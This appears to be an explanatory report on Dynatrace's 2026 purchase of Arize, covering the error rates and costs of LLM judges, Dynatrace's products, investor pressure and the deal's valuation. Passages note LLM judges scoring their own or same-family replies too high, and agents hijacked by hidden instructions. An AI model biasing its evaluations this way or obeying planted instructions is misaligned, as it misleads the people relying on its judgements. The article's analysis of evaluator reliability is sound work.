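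In a tutorial, Arize calls matching human ratings more than 85% of the time a reasonable target for most evaluators in live use. But if 9% of replies are bad, a judge that passes every reply meets that target, matching people 91% of the time, without catching any bad replies. Engineers therefore also need to measure recall, the share of bad replies that the judge flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Arize recommends both measures elsewhere in its documentation.

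### What 1,200 flags in 10,000 answers mean

Suppose a judge scores 10,000 answers and flags 1,200 as bad. Earlier checks against human labels showed that it catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The flag rate of 12% is not the share of bad answers, because it includes false alarms and leaves out the bad answers that the judge missed. If *b* is the true share of bad answers, then:

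0.12 = 0.80 × *b* + 0.05 × (1 − *b*)

The right-hand side simplifies to 0.05 + 0.75 × *b*, so:

*b* = (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75 ≈ 0.093

About 9.3% of the answers, or 933, are bad. The judge flagged about 747 of them and passed almost 190. It also flagged 5% of the 9,067 good answers, about 453. Its precision is therefore 62%, meaning that more than a third of its flags are false alarms. At two minutes per flag, a person needs 40 hours to review them all, including 15 hours spent on false alarms.

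The judge's precision falls as the agent improves. If only 2% of the answers were bad, the same judge would flag 160 bad answers and 490 good ones, so three in four flags would be false alarms. An engineer might conclude that the judge had gotten worse, when only the mix of answers had changed.

The estimate of 9.3% also depends on the two error rates, which companies often measure on few examples. Suppose they came from 200 labelled answers, in which the judge flagged 16 of 20 bad ones and 9 of 180 good ones. With the usual 95% margin of error, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. At 3%, almost 12% of answers would be bad, and at 9%, about 4% would be. The shop could not tell which from the flags alone. If a company labelled 100 answers and held back a quarter of them for the final measurement, that quarter would probably contain only two bad ones, far too few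 to measure recall.

A company can collect extra bad answers to measure recall, but then it has to recalculate precision for its live traffic. A set drawn only from failures overstates precision, because with no good answers in the set, there can be no false alarms and precision comes out at 100%. Arize mistakenly warns that such a set would understate precision.

The mix of good and bad answers also affects how to read vendors' benchmarks. Arize says all of Phoenix's judge prompts reach an F1 score of 85% or higher on benchmark datasets. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). On a benchmark in which half the answers were bad, the judge in the example would have a precision of 94% and an F1 of 86%, enough to meet Arize's standard. On the 10,000 live answers, its F1 is 70%. Arize's claim can therefore be true even if more than a third of the answers a judge flags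 for a customer are false alarms.

Scores also depend on the judge model. Arize's *When To Use Hallucination Eval Template* gives benchmark results for seven models using an early version of the hallucination prompt. GPT-4 had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.72. Google's PaLM 2 made no false alarms but had a recall of only 0.44, while Anthropic's Claude 2 had a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.80. Those models are long out of date, but a customer who changes the judge model still needs to measure the new model's errors.

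### What researchers have found about judges

The method became popular after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 on choosing the better of two chatbot replies. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The paper also found that AI judges could favour a reply for its position or length, or because they had written it themselves.

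*Judging the Judges* (Shi et al., 2025) tested 15 judges for position bias by showing them pairs of replies in both orders and checking whether their choices changed. Across more than 150,000 comparisons and 22 tasks, the bias was too systematic to be chance, and it varied greatly between judges and tasks. It was worst when the two replies were close in quality, which is often the case for engineers because a small change to a prompt usually has little effect on quality. Arize recommends running every such comparison in both orders and treating it as a tie if the winner changes, which doubles the cost. Judges that score one reply at a time avoid the problem.

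Scoring replies one at a time does not remove a judge's preference for its own work. A judge may also score its own replies higher because they are better, so *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) used human ratings as an independent measure of quality. It compared nine judges on more than 5,000 prompts and replies. Some, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave their own replies higher scores than the quality justified, and also favoured models from the same family.

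Such a bias could mislead the shop when it chooses a new model for its agent. Suppose the flags fall from 1,200 to 1,050 after a switch. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, the share of bad answers fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. But the flags would also fall to 1,050 if the answers were no better and the judge's bias toward the new model's style cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to 3.3%. To find out whether the answers improved, the shop can have people label some of the new model's answers or use a judge from another company.

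Two studies tested LLM judges on whole agent runs. One, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù et al., 2025), collected 1,302 runs of agents that carried out tasks on websites. Experts recorded whether each run succeeded, and 12 LLM judges then assessed the same runs. No judge was best on all five groups of tasks, and every judge had a precision below 70%, meaning that more than 30% of the runs it marked as successful had failed. Fixed rules counted too few successes because they rejected runs that reached the goal in ways their programmers hadn't expected.

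*TRAIL* (Deshpande et al., 2025), a paper from the evaluation-tool vendor Patronus AI, tested how well language models find errors in agent traces. People marked 841 errors in 148 traces, and the models had to locate each error and assign it to the right category. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. This task is much harder than deciding whether a run succeeded, but it is close to what a customer wants from a tool advertised as explaining why an agent failed.

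All these studies used judge models from 2025 or earlier. Today's models are far more capable, so the 11% in particular is a poor guide to how well a current judge would do. The studies still show that a judge's accuracy on short replies doesn't carry over to long traces, and that judges need to be checked against human labels for each use.

Using several judges can reduce errors. If three judges each had the error rates in the example and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would catch 90% of bad answers and wrongly flag only 0.7% of good ones. Precision would rise from 62% to 93%. But real judges are trained on similar text and given the same evidence, so they share many mistakes. Three judges given the shop's 2025 policy would probably all pass the telescope answer.

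People apply narrow yes-or-no criteria more consistently than a ten-point scale, which gives the judge a clearer standard to match, and engineers can see what a disagreement was about. These criteria can still miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. Human review catches some of them, and Arize's *LLM evaluation costs* recommends reserving it for cases where a mistake would have serious consequences or where judges keep disagreeing. It also advises checking a random sample of the answers that cheap judges passed. A company that reviews only flagged answers will not see the almost 190 bad ones that the judge passed.

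### The cost of judging everything, and what a sample misses

Every judgement requires another call to a language model. Arize estimates the cost of online evaluation by multiplying traffic volume, the share sampled, the number of things scored per request and the price per evaluation, then adding the cost of human review and storage. Scoring a 10% sample of 100,000 responses takes 10,000 calls with one judge and 30,000 with three.

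The refund conversation in the earlier example cost about half a cent. If a judge reads 1,500 tokens and writes 60 at the same prices, each judgement costs 0.36 cents. Three judges on all 100,000 conversations would cost $1,080, about twice the $550 that the agent costs. On a 10% sample, they would cost $108. Smaller judge models are cheaper, but their error rates may be higher.

Arize's *Run online evals on traces* recommends scoring everything only for critical or low-volume applications. It suggests scoring 10 to 50% for high volumes and 1 to 5% for very high ones. Such samples are enough to measure average quality. If the shop scores 1,000 of its 10,000 answers and the judge flags 12% of them, the flag rate for all 10,000 is probably within two percentage points of 12%.

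Splunk's *The Tokenomics of Trust* argues that a 10% sample almost never includes the rare run that does the damage, such as one where an agent gets stuck in a loop or is hijacked by hidden instructions. Splunk sells competing monitoring software and is arguing for evaluating everything. Whether it is right depends on how often the failure occurs. The table shows the chance that a judge sees and flags at least one case, assuming random sampling and an independent 80% chance of catching each bad answer the judge sees.

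| Share of answers scored | Failure occurs once | Failure occurs 10 times | Failure occurs 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 8% | 57% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |

Splunk is right that a 10% sample would probably miss a single disaster. A fault that recurs a hundred times will almost certainly produce a flag, but an engineer still has to notice the flag. In a sample of 1,000 answers, it would be one of about 120 flags, 45 of them false alarms.

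A company can keep most of the savings and miss fewer problems by checking some traffic more closely than the rest. Arize's *View eval results and costs* recommends running code checks on every span and the LLM judge on a sample. A shop could have a program compare every promised refund with the payment records, and have a judge score every conversation that involves more than $200 and a 5% sample of the rest. This works for risks the shop has foreseen.

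The sample can also become outdated as customers change. Arize cites *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, in which Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared models trained on earlier prompts with models trained on the newer or different prompts they would face. The models trained on earlier prompts lost 73% of the comparisons on average. They lost about 44% when only time had passed, but 87 to 88% when the prompts came from different user groups or regions. The study did not test judges, but a shop that expands into a new country still has good reason to label some of its new customers' conversations and score more of them, since a random 5% of all traffic might contain very few.

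Scoring every answer would not prevent harm by itself. Arize's online evaluators score traces after they arrive, so the customer usually has the reply, or the wrong refund, before it is scored. To stop a bad action, the shop needs a check inside the agent's own software that runs before the payment is made.

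## Dynatrace and its rivals before the deal

Before August 2026, Dynatrace did little of this scoring. It sold mainly to operations teams at large companies. On the company's August earnings call, chief financial officer Jim Benson said its average customer brought in well over $500,000 in annual recurring revenue (AllMind's transcript, *Q1 2027 Dynatrace Inc Earnings Call*, 2026).

Bernd Greifeneder, now Dynatrace's chief technology officer, founded the company in Linz, Austria, in 2005. Compuware, an American software company, bought it in 2011. The private equity firm Thoma Bravo took over Compuware in 2014 and listed Dynatrace on the New York Stock Exchange in 2019.

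### How the platform finds a cause

Dynatrace collects much of its data through OneAgent, a program that an operations team installs on each machine. In monitoring, "agent" has long meant a small program that gathers data, and the name doesn't refer to AI agents. OneAgent detects what is running on the machine and adds monitoring code to programs in common languages, such as Java, as they start. Developers get traces and metrics without writing the instrumentation themselves. For programs that OneAgent can't instrument, developers can send OpenTelemetry data.

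The data goes into Grail, which Dynatrace describes as a single store for metrics, logs, traces, user sessions, and business and security data. Another component, Smartscape, keeps a live map of the dependencies among programs and machines. In the demonstration shop, the front end depends on checkout, checkout on shipping, shipping on a service that calculates delivery quotes, and that service on the machine it runs on.

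The map is useful because one fault often sets off many alerts. Suppose the disk fills up on the machine that calculates quotes. Quotes slow down, and so do shipping, checkout and the front end, which all wait for them. Four teams may each get an alert. Dynatrace's software starts at the slow front end and follows the map through the slow services, including shipping and quotes, to the full disk. It skips the cart and payment services because they are normal. The engineers then see one problem with one cause. If the accounting service slowed down in the same minute, a tool that only looked for simultaneous changes might identify it as the cause. Dynatrace's software would rule it out because the map shows that the front end doesn't wait for accounting.

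Dynatrace calls this method deterministic AI, meaning that the same data should always lead to the same answer. In January 2026 the company combined it with agents built on language models, under the name Dynatrace Intelligence. In Dynatrace's own benchmark, another company's agent for reliability engineers solved problems up to 12 times more often with this help, three times faster and at half the cost. Where the gain was twelvefold, the agent had solved at most one in twelve problems on its own, a very weak starting point. The benchmark also doesn't show how an agent would do with a rival's data.

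The search for a cause also has to start from a symptom, such as a slow response or a rise in errors. When the refund agent quotes last year's policy, every measurement is normal, so the search does not start.

### What Dynatrace offered for AI applications

Dynatrace had monitored language models for some time. AIwire (2025) listed features that tracked the models' errors, response times and token use, and forecast changes in their cost. Dynatrace later extended this monitoring to agents, including those that customers run on Amazon's AgentCore service.

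In January 2026, Dynatrace (2026) announced traces that link a model call to the services, databases and cloud machines behind it. These traces were its main advantage over a tool made only for AI engineers. In the earlier example, where a slow catalogue database led the agent to deny selling telescopes, an engineer could follow one trace from the false reply to the database.

Dynatrace also released an application for this work. It shows the full text of prompts and replies, the model version, the token count and the tree of spans for each agent, according to the company's *AI Observability app*. Its *AI Observability preview* describes a map of agents, models and the companies that supply them, which engineers can use to find communication faults between an agent, its tools and its model.

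Dynatrace also advertised guardrails, checks that block unsafe inputs or outputs. Dynatrace's *Frequently asked questions* explains that customers have to set these up with their model provider. Dynatrace then collects the results, and customers can build alerts on them, but another company's software does the blocking.

Analysts agreed that Dynatrace was weak in evaluation, though they differed on how weak. Dynatrace advertised scoring by an LLM judge, with alerts when quality changed, and had an evaluation tool called dt-evals, which it is now retiring in favour of Arize AX. Torsten Volk of the research firm Omdia therefore slightly overstated the weakness when he told TechTarget that Dynatrace's AI observability "was just focused on standard metrics" and did not look at what models produced. NAND Research's *Dynatrace Arize Acquisition* is more accurate in concluding that Dynatrace had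 not developed evaluation "to a comparable depth".

The gap mattered most before release, because Dynatrace had concentrated on applications already in use. An engineer using Dynatrace could have read the refund agent's prompts and found the outdated policy in them. To test a repaired agent, she would also have needed the test sets, version comparisons and human labels that Arize had built its product around.

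Buyers seemed to want both AI monitoring and a single platform for all their monitoring. TechTarget cites an Omdia survey of 400 IT professionals and developers from late 2025, in which 53% said that monitoring core AI metrics, such as accuracy, drift, latency and cost, was important, and 49% wanted to monitor AI on the same platform as their other applications and infrastructure. With 400 respondents, the difference is too small to show which they valued more.

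### DevCycle, Bindplane and Bluebox

Arize was Dynatrace's third acquisition of 2026. In January, Dynatrace bought DevCycle, which began in 2011 as Taplytics, according to TechTarget's *Dynatrace DevCycle buy continues observability consolidation*. DevCycle manages feature flags, which are switches in a program's code that turn a feature on or off for chosen users without a new release. With a flag, the shop could try a new prompt for its refund agent on 5% of its customers, then gradually raise the share if nothing went wrong.

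Dynatrace argued that companies often change feature flags without seeing how the change affects speed, errors or sales. If the flags are connected to monitoring, software can switch off a new feature in a region where it causes problems. DevCycle follows OpenFeature, an open standard for feature flags that Dynatrace started in 2022, so customers can also connect flag systems from other companies. Alois Reitbauer, Dynatrace's chief technology strategist, described the aim as "active systems of control", meaning the software would act on problems as well as report them.

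Dynatrace also proposed using DevCycle to compare prompts on live traffic by latency, quality and user behaviour. Dynatrace could already measure latency well, but comparing quality requires a reliable evaluator, so DevCycle was more useful when combined with a product like Arize's.

On 8 April, Dynatrace (2026) agreed to buy Bindplane, which makes a telemetry pipeline, software that processes data on its way from the systems that emit it to the places that store it. The pipeline can drop repetitive log messages to save on storage, mask card numbers and send the rest to one or more destinations. Dynatrace wanted Bindplane mainly to bring in logs from more sources and to help customers switch from older monitoring tools. Bindplane can also route data to Dynatrace's competitors, so the purchase also made it easier for customers to leave.

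Masking matters more with AI applications because their traces can contain whatever customers typed. A conventional trace of an order might hold an order number and an amount, while a trace of the refund agent could include a customer's address, illness or bank details.

The Bindplane business that Dynatrace acquired had $13 million of ARR, about 0.6% of Dynatrace's own. Benson said this was more than the roughly $10 million the company had first indicated. Dynatrace expected the acquisition to have no material effect on its fiscal 2027 results.

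By early August, Dynatrace had also begun a private preview of Bluebox, which it developed itself. Bluebox supplies information to coding agents, the AI agents that write and change software. A coding agent can read a program's source code, but the code doesn't show how the program behaves under real traffic. According to Dynatrace's *bluebox*, the product scans the code, maps the running services and gives the coding agent a short briefing before it starts work. After release, it monitors response times and errors. If a change causes a fault, Bluebox identifies the change and opens an issue on GitHub, a site where developers keep and discuss code. The issue includes the trace and the faulty lines. The coding agent or a developer writes the repair, and Bluebox then checks whether the fault is gone.

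theCUBE Research's *Dynatrace BlueBox Targets the Enterprise AI Production Gap with Runtime-Aware Autonomous Development* reports that people still have to approve Bluebox's repairs before release, although Dynatrace eventually wants the process to run with little human help. The same analysis notes that the product is for teams building new AI-first applications, not for modernising old ones. These teams differ from Dynatrace's usual buyers. Developers sign up for Bluebox with a GitHub account, without a credit card and outside the main Dynatrace platform. Phoenix had long reached developers in a similar way.

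Bluebox and Arize both involve agents and suggest repairs, but Bluebox is for software that AI agents have written, while Arize is for applications that use AI to do their work. Software written by agents may have no AI in it, as with an ordinary web shop. Bluebox checks for slow responses, errors and missed service targets, so it would not have detected the refund agent's mistake.

### Starboard Value's demands

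While Dynatrace was adding products, the activist investor Starboard Value was pressing it to raise its profits. Activist investors buy shares in a company and then push for changes. Starboard Value (2026) published a letter to Dynatrace's management and board on 28 April 2026. Reuters reported that Dynatrace's shares had fallen about 18% since the start of the year, as investors worried that AI would automate the work that many software companies charge for. The shares rose more than 4% in early trading on the day of the letter.

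Starboard thought investors had misjudged Dynatrace, since companies that use more AI would have more to monitor. It also showed that the shares had done badly well before the worries about AI. Its figures for total shareholder returns, which include dividends, run to 24 April 2026:

| Period | Dynatrace | Datadog | Fund of US software shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −18% | +42% | about 0% |
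| 3 years | −16% | +92% | +44% |
| 5 years | −29% | +55% | +19% |

How far Dynatrace's shares trailed Datadog's depends on the starting date. Over four years, Datadog's shares fell 1% and Dynatrace's fell 17%. But Dynatrace came last over every period in the letter.

Starboard complained mainly about profit margins. Dynatrace's revenue had almost tripled in five years while its adjusted operating margin had stayed about the same. Each additional dollar of revenue had produced just over 30 cents of adjusted operating profit, compared with about 40 cents at similar companies. Starboard wanted Dynatrace to reach 40 cents and to raise its margin by at least 500 basis points by fiscal 2029.

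If revenue grew by 14% a year, it would rise from $2,018 million in fiscal 2026 to about $2,990 million in fiscal 2029. If 40 cents of each additional dollar of revenue became non-GAAP operating profit, that profit would rise from $592 million to about $981 million, and the margin would rise from 29.3% to 32.8%. This rough calculation gives an increase of about 350 basis points, which agrees with Starboard's own estimate. The other 150 basis points would have to come from cutting costs. Starboard believed that Dynatrace could save $75 million a year in sales and marketing without growing more slowly, which would alone add about 250 basis points to the margin in fiscal 2029.

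In the letter, Starboard also criticised Dynatrace's product development, saying that new products had generally missed their first revenue targets. Starboard asked only for more discipline in research spending, though the missed targets could also be an argument for buying products that already have customers.

Starboard wanted Dynatrace to return much of the cash to shareholders by spending more than $2.5 billion, about a quarter of its market value, on share buybacks over three years. Dynatrace had approved a $1 billion buyback programme in February and had used $426 million of it by the end of June. A large acquisition would leave less cash for buybacks. Arize's $915 million price, though partly payable in shares, was well above Dynatrace's fiscal 2026 free cash flow of $529 million.

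Starboard also told the board to be "open to all paths", which in context included selling the company. It mentioned two earlier deals, Cisco's purchase of Splunk and Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Chronosphere, in which companies with large security businesses bought observability firms.

Dynatrace's response was conciliatory. The company confirmed that it had met Starboard and promised to "evaluate their ideas", according to Bloomberg's *Dynatrace to Discuss Ideas With Starboard After Firm Takes Stake* (2026). On 1 July, after talks with Starboard, Dynatrace appointed George Riedel and Dan Streetman as directors. Riedel had run the messaging-security company Cloudmark, and Streetman was chief executive of Tanium, which sells cybersecurity and systems-management software.

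The company also promised to hold an investor day after its July to September results to explain how it would become a "Rule of 50" company in fiscal 2029. Dynatrace defines this as ARR growth and non-GAAP operating margin adding up to 50%. In the June quarter, growth was 17% and the margin was 29%, for a total of 46%.

An acquisition can raise or lower this sum. At Dynatrace's size in June, every $21 million of acquired ARR would add about one percentage point to growth for a year. But a business that was losing money would lower the margin for longer than it raised growth. The target for the sum therefore gave management a reason to look for fast-growing companies and to bring their costs under control before fiscal 2029.

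### The business in August and the promise of AI

On 5 August, eight days before the Arize agreement, Dynatrace (2026) reported its results for the quarter to 30 June.

| Measure | Quarter to June 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| ARR | $2,136 million | +17% |
| Revenue | $555 million | +16% |
| GAAP operating profit | $71 million | +15% |
| Non-GAAP operating profit | $162 million | +13% |
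| Non-GAAP operating margin | 29% | down from 30% |

Dynatrace's ARR grew by $85 million during the quarter, after adjusting for exchange rates. That was 66% more than in the same quarter of 2025, or 41% more without Bindplane. Benson warned investors not to expect this every quarter, because a few large contracts can make a big difference. Over 12 months, the ARR Dynatrace added without acquisitions was up 17%.

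The figures for new customers show why the warning was fair. Dynatrace gained 122 new customers, whose first contracts averaged almost $285,000 a year, or about $35 million in total. One of the contracts, with a large Latin American financial institution, was worth at least $10 million a year. The other 121 averaged about $205,000 or less. Management kept its forecast for full-year ARR growth at 15.5 to 16.5% in constant currency. Benson announced that he would retire by the end of March 2027, so a new finance chief would take over much of the work on Starboard's margin demands.

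Chief executive Rick McConnell told investors that AI would increase revenue in three ways. AI applications produce far more telemetry than older software, and customers pay to have it stored and analysed. Customers would also pay to check whether their AI gave accurate answers. Finally, Dynatrace charges them when they use its own AI agents, for example to investigate a fault.

More than 1,000 customers were using Dynatrace to monitor AI applications, up from about 850 a quarter earlier. More than 800 were using its own agents, up from about 500. McConnell also said, according to AllMind's transcript, that these customers' usage was growing 1.5 times as fast as that of others. This fits the idea that AI increases spending, but the causation may partly run the other way, because companies that are expanding their computer systems quickly may also adopt AI early.

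Increased usage also takes time to show up in ARR. Most of Dynatrace's ARR comes from a subscription in which a customer commits to spend a certain amount each year on any of its products. Extra telemetry from an AI agent uses up that amount sooner. Dynatrace excludes charges above the commitment from ARR, so ARR rises only when the customer commits to spend more. Benson said that about 70% of renewals and annual resets fall in the second half of the financial year, from October to March. The results for June could therefore show very little of what AI might add.

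Dynatrace gave no revenue figure for AI observability, but it reported annualised log usage of $200 million, almost double the level two quarters earlier. Koji Ikeda, an analyst at Bank of America, asked whether AI could become big enough to make up for a slowdown in logs. Benson replied that he did not expect logs to slow down and expected both to grow, which left open how big the AI business was likely to become.

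McConnell estimated that the AI observability market would be worth more than $10 billion a year by 2030 and was growing by more than 50% annually. Five days later, he told an investor conference that the growth rate was "40%, 50%", according to NAND Research. If the market reaches $10 billion in 2030, it would be worth about $2 billion in 2026 at 50% annual growth, or about $2.6 billion at 40%. McConnell's figures are estimates from a company that sells to this market.

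The customers McConnell described on the call fit the product's strengths. A digital insurer had found that an outdated model version was using more tokens than necessary. A large bank or similar institution was tracking its AI costs and keeping a record from each prompt to its response, for compliance and audit. He did not mention the quality of the answers in either case. Yet he told the same investors that AI applications can "operate perfectly and still produce incorrect results", and that checking an AI system's behaviour before release was becoming one of the most important parts of observability.

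### Rivals' products and purchases

Datadog, which Starboard called Dynatrace's closest listed competitor, had built its own product for monitoring and testing AI agents. Datadog's *AI Agent Observability* describes software that traces an agent's model calls, tool calls and guardrail checks, and helps engineers find errors that raise no alarm, such as a wrong choice of tool. Engineers can also test a new prompt or model on examples from live use before releasing it. Datadog's customers could therefore get both ordinary monitoring and pre-release evaluation from one supplier. The description is Datadog's own marketing and gives no error rates for its evaluators, so it doesn't establish that they were as good as Arize's. Datadog also invested in Arize in 2025, which suggests that it saw value in a specialist's product as well.

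TechTarget reported that Cisco acquired Galileo, which evaluates AI agents, in April 2026. Galileo's software works with Splunk, the monitoring business Cisco already owned, so the deal closely resembled Dynatrace's purchase of Arize four months later. Harness, which sells tools for testing and releasing software, added support for building agents in July.

Competition also came from companies outside conventional monitoring. Databricks, whose customers store and analyse data on its platform, offered tools for adjusting LLM judges to match human labels. Langfuse offered tracing and evaluation under a more permissive licence than Phoenix's. An AI team could use either without asking its operations colleagues to replace Dynatrace.

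This made waiting risky for Dynatrace. If a company's AI team adopted Datadog's product to test its agents, Datadog could then offer to take over the rest of the company's monitoring. Benson told investors that replacing several monitoring tools with one was Dynatrace's most successful sales pitch. That pitch was harder to make to a customer that still needed a separate tool for evaluation.

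## The August 2026 agreement and its price

Dynatrace lacked an evaluation product and decided to buy one, signing a definitive agreement to acquire Arize on 13 August 2026. The $915 million price was 2.3 times the valuation investors gave Arize in February 2025. Only one directory reports that Arize also raised $100 million in April 2026. If it did, part of the increase was cash from the new investors.

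### Cash for investors, shares for staff

Dynatrace called the purchase a "cash and stock transaction". About $815 million of the price was cash, and the rest, roughly $100 million, was replacement equity awards for Arize employees who joined Dynatrace.

Start-ups usually pay their staff partly in shares or share options that they earn, or "vest", over several years. An Arize engineer might have held $200,000 of awards due to vest over the next two years. Once Dynatrace owned all of Arize, she could no longer receive Arize shares, so Dynatrace would give her awards of similar value in Dynatrace shares. She would normally have to stay in her job to collect them, and if Dynatrace's share price fell by 10% in the meantime, they would be worth $180,000. Awards to Arize staff would average $500,000 each across the 200 employees that TechTarget reported, though companies rarely spread such awards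 evenly.

Under the terms Dynatrace announced, only employees would receive shares, and Arize's outside investors would receive cash. The phrase "cash and stock" can therefore mislead, because in many takeovers it means that the target's owners receive some of the buyer's shares and so have a stake in how the deal turns out. Arize's outside investors included Datadog, so Dynatrace would be paying one of its main competitors for its stake in Arize.

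The price was subject to "customary adjustments". These usually account for the cash, debts and unpaid bills a company has when the sale closes, so the final sum could differ somewhat from $915 million.

Dynatrace planned to pay from its cash, an existing credit facility (a standing agreement to borrow up to a limit), or both. At that Thursday's closing price, $815 million spent on the share buybacks that Starboard wanted would have bought 5.6% of the company. Dynatrace said the purchase would not materially affect its buyback programme, which had $574 million left at the end of June. Together, the purchase and the remaining buybacks came to more than two and a half years of free cash flow at the fiscal 2026 rate, which helps explain why Dynatrace mentioned borrowing.

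Closing the deal depended on regulators' reviews and other customary conditions. American law generally requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities of a purchase this large and wait, normally 30 days, before completing it. Dynatrace expected to close by the end of September or early the next quarter, and Daws reported that the deal was completed seven weeks after it was signed.

Both founders were to join Dynatrace at closing. Lopatecki would continue to lead the Arize team and report directly to McConnell, Dynatrace's chief executive. Constellation Research's *Dynatrace acquires Arize, accelerates AI observability efforts* (2026) states that both founders would report to McConnell, but Dynatrace's announcement gives that reporting line only for Lopatecki and does not specify Dhinakaran's new role.

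J.P. Morgan was Dynatrace's financial adviser, and Goodwin was its legal adviser. The investment bank Qatalyst Partners and the law firm DLA Piper advised Arize.

### What Arize probably earned

Neither company disclosed Arize's ARR in the announcement, and NAND Research still knew of no figure when it wrote about the deal afterward. Any estimate must therefore be inferred from Dynatrace's forecast that Arize would add about two percentage points to Dynatrace's ARR growth in fiscal 2027.

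That growth rate compares ARR on 31 March 2027 with the $2,054 million that Dynatrace reported for 31 March 2026. Dynatrace did not own Arize in March 2026, so all of Arize's ARR in March 2027 counts as growth. Two per cent of $2,054 million is $41 million. The price was about 22 times that amount, or 20 times counting only the cash.

Dynatrace's figure of 200 basis points was approximate. If the true figure were between 175 and 225, Arize's ARR would be $36 million to $46 million, and the price would be 20 to 25 times ARR. Such early estimates can also be wrong, as Dynatrace's first figure for Bindplane was.

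The $41 million in ARR is also a forecast for March 2027. Arize was growing, so its ARR on the day of the agreement was presumably lower, which would make the price a higher multiple of ARR. How much higher depends on Arize's growth rate, which neither company disclosed.

### How the price compares with Dynatrace's own value

Investors valued Dynatrace itself at a far lower multiple of ARR. MT Newswires' *Dynatrace's Arize Acquisition Seen to Accelerate Organic Growth, RBC Capital Markets Says* gives a share price of $49.78 on Friday 14 August, down $0.97 from the close of $50.75 on the day of the announcement. Google lists 289 million Dynatrace shares, which makes the company worth about $14.7 billion at that closing price, or 6.9 times its June ARR of $2,136 million. Subtracting Dynatrace's cash would lower the ratio somewhat.

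A fair comparison uses ARR at the same date for both companies. If Dynatrace's ARR grew by 16% in fiscal 2027, the midpoint of its pre-deal forecast, it would reach $2,383 million in March 2027. On that basis, investors were paying $6.20 for each dollar of Dynatrace's ARR, while Dynatrace was paying $22.30 for each dollar of Arize's, or 3.6 times as much.

Buyers usually pay a premium for a whole company, and a faster-growing business is worth more per dollar of current sales. Still, the gap shows how much growth Dynatrace was paying for. Investors valued Dynatrace at 6.9 times ARR in August. At that ratio, Arize would need ARR of $133 million to be worth $915 million. The table starts from ARR of $41 million in March 2027 and shows the effect of different growth rates.

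| Arize's annual growth | Implied ARR in August 2026 | Price as a multiple of that ARR | ARR reaches $133 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $35 million | 26 | autumn 2031 |
| 50% | $32 million | 29 | early 2030 |
| 100% | $27 million | 34 | late 2028 |

These dates don't account for Arize's losses before then, or for the return Dynatrace could have earned by spending the money differently. They also leave out any extra sales of Dynatrace's older products to Arize's customers, which would make the purchase look better.

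Selling Arize's products to Dynatrace's existing customers could shorten the wait. If 1,000 of the customers who already used Dynatrace to monitor AI applications each spent $92,000 a year on Arize, Arize's ARR would rise from $41 million to $133 million without any other growth. An average Dynatrace customer would have to spend up to 18% more, which is a large increase to expect from every customer, but some large ones could spend several times as much.

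### The cost to the profit margin

Dynatrace expected Arize to reduce its non-GAAP operating margin by about 1.75 percentage points in fiscal 2027. That is about $40 million of operating profit at the midpoint of Dynatrace's revenue forecast for the year, which was $2.30 to $2.32 billion according to Constellation Research.

Arize's losses would account for only part of the drop in margin, because adding a business that broke even would also lower it. Suppose Dynatrace alone would have earned 29% on revenue of $2,310 million, or $670 million. Dynatrace would own Arize for about half of the financial year, and Arize might bring in $18 million of revenue in that time. A margin of 27.25% on the combined revenue of $2,328 million would be $634 million. On these assumptions, Arize would lose about $35 million in six months, spending about $3 for every dollar of revenue.

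Those costs would be about $53 million in half a year, or more than $500,000 a year for each of 200 employees. This is too much for salaries alone, particularly since the non-GAAP figures exclude share-based pay. The forecast therefore probably includes large computing bills, or plans to hire more people and spend more on sales after the acquisition.

The non-GAAP margin excludes the $915 million purchase price, the write-down of acquired assets and the cost of the replacement awards. Operating margins also exclude the interest that $815 million would have earned, about $16 million over six months at 4%. The full effect on Dynatrace's GAAP profits would therefore be considerably larger than 175 basis points suggests.

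The purchase adds 2 points to Dynatrace's growth in fiscal 2027 and takes 1.75 points from its margin, so the company's "Rule of 50" figure, the sum of the two, rises by a quarter of a point.

Arize would contribute less to growth the next year, when its ARR would also be in the starting figure. If the rest of Dynatrace grew by 14% in fiscal 2028, Arize would add 0.6 points to the combined growth rate by growing 50%, or 1.5 points by doubling. Its costs would count for twelve months instead of six. Dynatrace said it expected the margin to expand "from fiscal 2027 levels" in fiscal 2028 and after. That would improve on the lowered margin, but the statement included no date for recovering the 175 basis points. The purchase also made Starboard's margin target harder to reach.

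### Where the $10 billion forecast comes from

Dynatrace justified the cost mainly by the growth of the market. In its announcement, it described AI observability as "projected to exceed $10 billion by 2030" but did not say who made the projection or publish a calculation. The legal notice at the end lists the market's expected growth and 2030 size among Dynatrace's own forward-looking statements, which rest on the company's assumptions. CRN repeated the figure and attributed it to Dynatrace. McConnell had used it with investors on 5 August and again on 10 August, when he described AI observability as an addition to an overall observability market of "$80 billion or so".

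Independent estimates of the whole observability market are far below $80 billion. MarketsandMarkets' *Observability Tools & Platforms Market Size, Share & Growth Forecast to 2031* forecasts that sales will grow 14.1% a year, from $11.9 billion in 2026 to $23 billion in 2031. At that rate, sales would be about $20 billion in 2030, and Dynatrace's forecast for AI observability alone would equal half of that. An older forecast from Constellation Research has the market growing from about $2.5 billion to about $5 billion by 2030. It must cover a much narrower group of products or be too low, because Dynatrace alone had revenue of $2 billion in fiscal 2026.

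Market researchers define "observability" differently, so these figures can't disprove Dynatrace's, but they show that such forecasts depend heavily on what the forecaster counts.

Arize's size suggests that Dynatrace's market forecast covers a great deal. Dynatrace calls Arize "the category leader", but if Arize's ARR was around $32 million in August, it had less than 2% of the $2 billion or more that McConnell's forecast implies for 2026. This is probably because Dynatrace's definition of AI observability goes well beyond evaluating and tracing agents. It also covers the health of the underlying machines, the business processes that depend on an application, and how fully the application uses its GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models. Much of the $10 billion would then go to products of the kind Dynatrace already sold.

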